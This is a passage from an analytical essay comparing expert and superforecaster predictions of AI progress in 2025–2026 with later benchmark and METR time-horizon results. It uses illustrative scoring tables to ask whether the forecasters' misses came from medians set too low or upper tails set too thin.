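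Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared LEAP forecasts, including his own, with later results. He had expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, more than most panellists did. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by December 2027. Todd writes that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and that it seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September, though formal validation could take several years. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for that kind of achievement was about 2054.

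LEAP's spring 2026 survey asked about METR's 80% time horizon as well as AGI. METR times human experts on software tasks and fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 80%, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a value of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

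The expert forecast implies the horizon would double about every seven months. If it doubled every four months, it would reach about 6.4 hours by the end of the year. Todd writes that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent, faster trend would last, and that his forecasts were often halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. Someone who thought the slow trend more likely could sensibly have given a median near 3.4 hours and a long tail reaching past 6.4. Todd's own forecast was higher, with a median of 6 hours and a range of about 5 to 9. The upper end of that range was three times as far from the median as the lower end.

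The latest measurements are in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can now finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and this length doubles every 3.6 months. Faisal gives no success rate for the work-week figure, so it can't be compared directly with the panel's forecast. At that rate of doubling, though, an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes in May would become about 14 hours by the end of December. The ratios in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* imply lower 80% horizons of about six to nine hours for models in use at Google and OpenAI. Both estimates are extrapolations, but they are well above the panel's medians.

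The horizon itself is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including failed human attempts raises horizons by 28–47%, and that a systematic error in the human times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The smaller correction alone would lift METR's May value above the panel's median for December. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the evidence that the panel misjudged the growth rate is stronger than the evidence that it misjudged the level.

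A high benchmark result also doesn't show that forecasters underestimated AI's usefulness. Naam calculates from company data that, in real work, models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI.

### A centre set too low or a tail set too thin

These misses may have happened because forecasters set their whole distributions too low, or because their medians were reasonable but they gave too little probability to very fast progress. High results alone can hardly distinguish the two explanations, as the earlier comparison of PIT percentiles showed.

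Suppose a forecaster predicts an index of AI progress, which has no upper limit, with a normal distribution that has a median of 50 and a standard deviation of 15. The forecast gives a 9% chance to a value above 70, but the correct figure is 25%. Either raising the median to 60 or keeping it at 50 and doubling the width of the upper half would raise that chance to 25%. The table shows where results would fall in the original forecast if each correction were right.

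| Share of results | Forecast correct | Centre too low | Upper tail too thin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| In the top fifth | 20% | 43% | 34% |
| In the top tenth | 10% | 27% | 26% |
| In the bottom tenth | 10% | 3% | 10% |

Few results fall in the lower half of a forecast whose centre is too low, while about half do if only the upper tail is too thin. This is the main difference between the two errors, so an analyst needs to know how often progress was slower than forecast to tell them apart. Articles about surprising AI progress tend to leave out the questions on which progress was slower.

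If the superforecasters' four results were independent, for example, four results in the top fifth would be 2.7 times as likely with the low centre as with the thin tail. If the results always moved together, they would count as one, and the ratio would be 1.3. Neither ratio is strong evidence, and their exact values depend on the invented numbers.

Epoch AI found that scores on its five AI benchmarks were quite strongly correlated, perhaps because they all reflect the same general capability. Naam describes a rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch AI's index of general capability. One strong new model can therefore push mathematics, programming and hacking scores above their forecasts within weeks. If forecasting errors have a correlation of 0.7 between benchmarks, four benchmarks estimate the average error about as precisely as 1.3 independent ones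 would, and a hundred only as precisely as 1.4.

Forecasts from different years provide more independent evidence, but not much more if one change in trend explains several of the misses. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports that a METR employee's predictions for 2026, made in January, already seemed much too conservative about a month later. The same acceleration that surprised LEAP's experts may well explain this miss, in which case it isn't separate evidence that forecasters neglect their upper tails.

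Some forecasts have overestimated AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that quantitative measures of AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario, and later revised this to about 75%. The scenario's central expectation was much higher than the superforecasters'. This fits the idea that the misses depended mainly on where forecasters put the centre of their distributions, although one scenario is not enough to establish it.

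### A comparison at equal medians

The individual forecasts could show more than the group medians do. An analyst could take forecasters who gave the same median on the same question and check whether those whose distributions skewed further upward scored better. Because they all forecast the same outcome, differences in difficulty between questions wouldn't affect the comparison.

Three invented forecasts of the 80% time horizon each consist of a 10th percentile, a median and a 90th percentile, with an 80% interval 4 hours wide. For the 90th percentile, the score adds 0.9 points for every hour the result is above it and 0.1 for every hour below. For the 10th percentile, it adds 0.1 points for every hour above and 0.9 for every hour below. For the median, it adds 0.5 points per hour in either direction. Lower scores are better.

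| Forecast (hours) | Result of 2 hours | Result of 3.5 hours | Result of 7 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric: 1.5, 3.5, 5.5 | 1.15 | 0.40 | 3.65 |
| Skewed upwards: 2.5, 3.5, 6.5 | 1.65 | 0.40 | 2.65 |
| Higher centre: 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 | 2.15 | 0.90 | 2.15 |

The first two forecasts have the same median and tie whenever the result lies inside both intervals. Only a result below 2.5 hours or above 5.5 hours can separate them, so most questions would not help compare them.

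If the result is 7 hours, the skewed forecast beats the symmetric one, but the forecast with the higher centre beats both. In a run of high results, upward skew would improve scores even if the only fault was a low centre. So the analyst should first shift every distribution up by the average shortfall of the medians on other questions, then compare people with equal medians. If skew still improves scores, the upper tails were probably too thin; if it doesn't, a low centre is the better explanation.

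The comparison also has to include questions on which progress was slow. Someone who skews every forecast upwards will look good while AI keeps exceeding expectations, even if they know nothing about the particular questions. A forecaster with information about the tails would have shown more upward skew on Cybench, where the result was far above the median, than on SWE-Bench Verified, where it was below the median.

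Nobody seems to have published such a test on AI questions. The nearest comparison in Epoch AI's review groups people by when they expected machines to surpass humans, instead of by the shape of their forecasts. Those who expected it by 2030 scored slightly worse on the five benchmarks than those who expected it later, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.39).

The AI Digest survey would be a good place to start, since it has 111 to 149 usable intervals for each of its seven numerical questions. But only the results for Cybench, revenue and public concern were very far from the median forecast, so even with hundreds of intervals, the test would depend largely on those three results.
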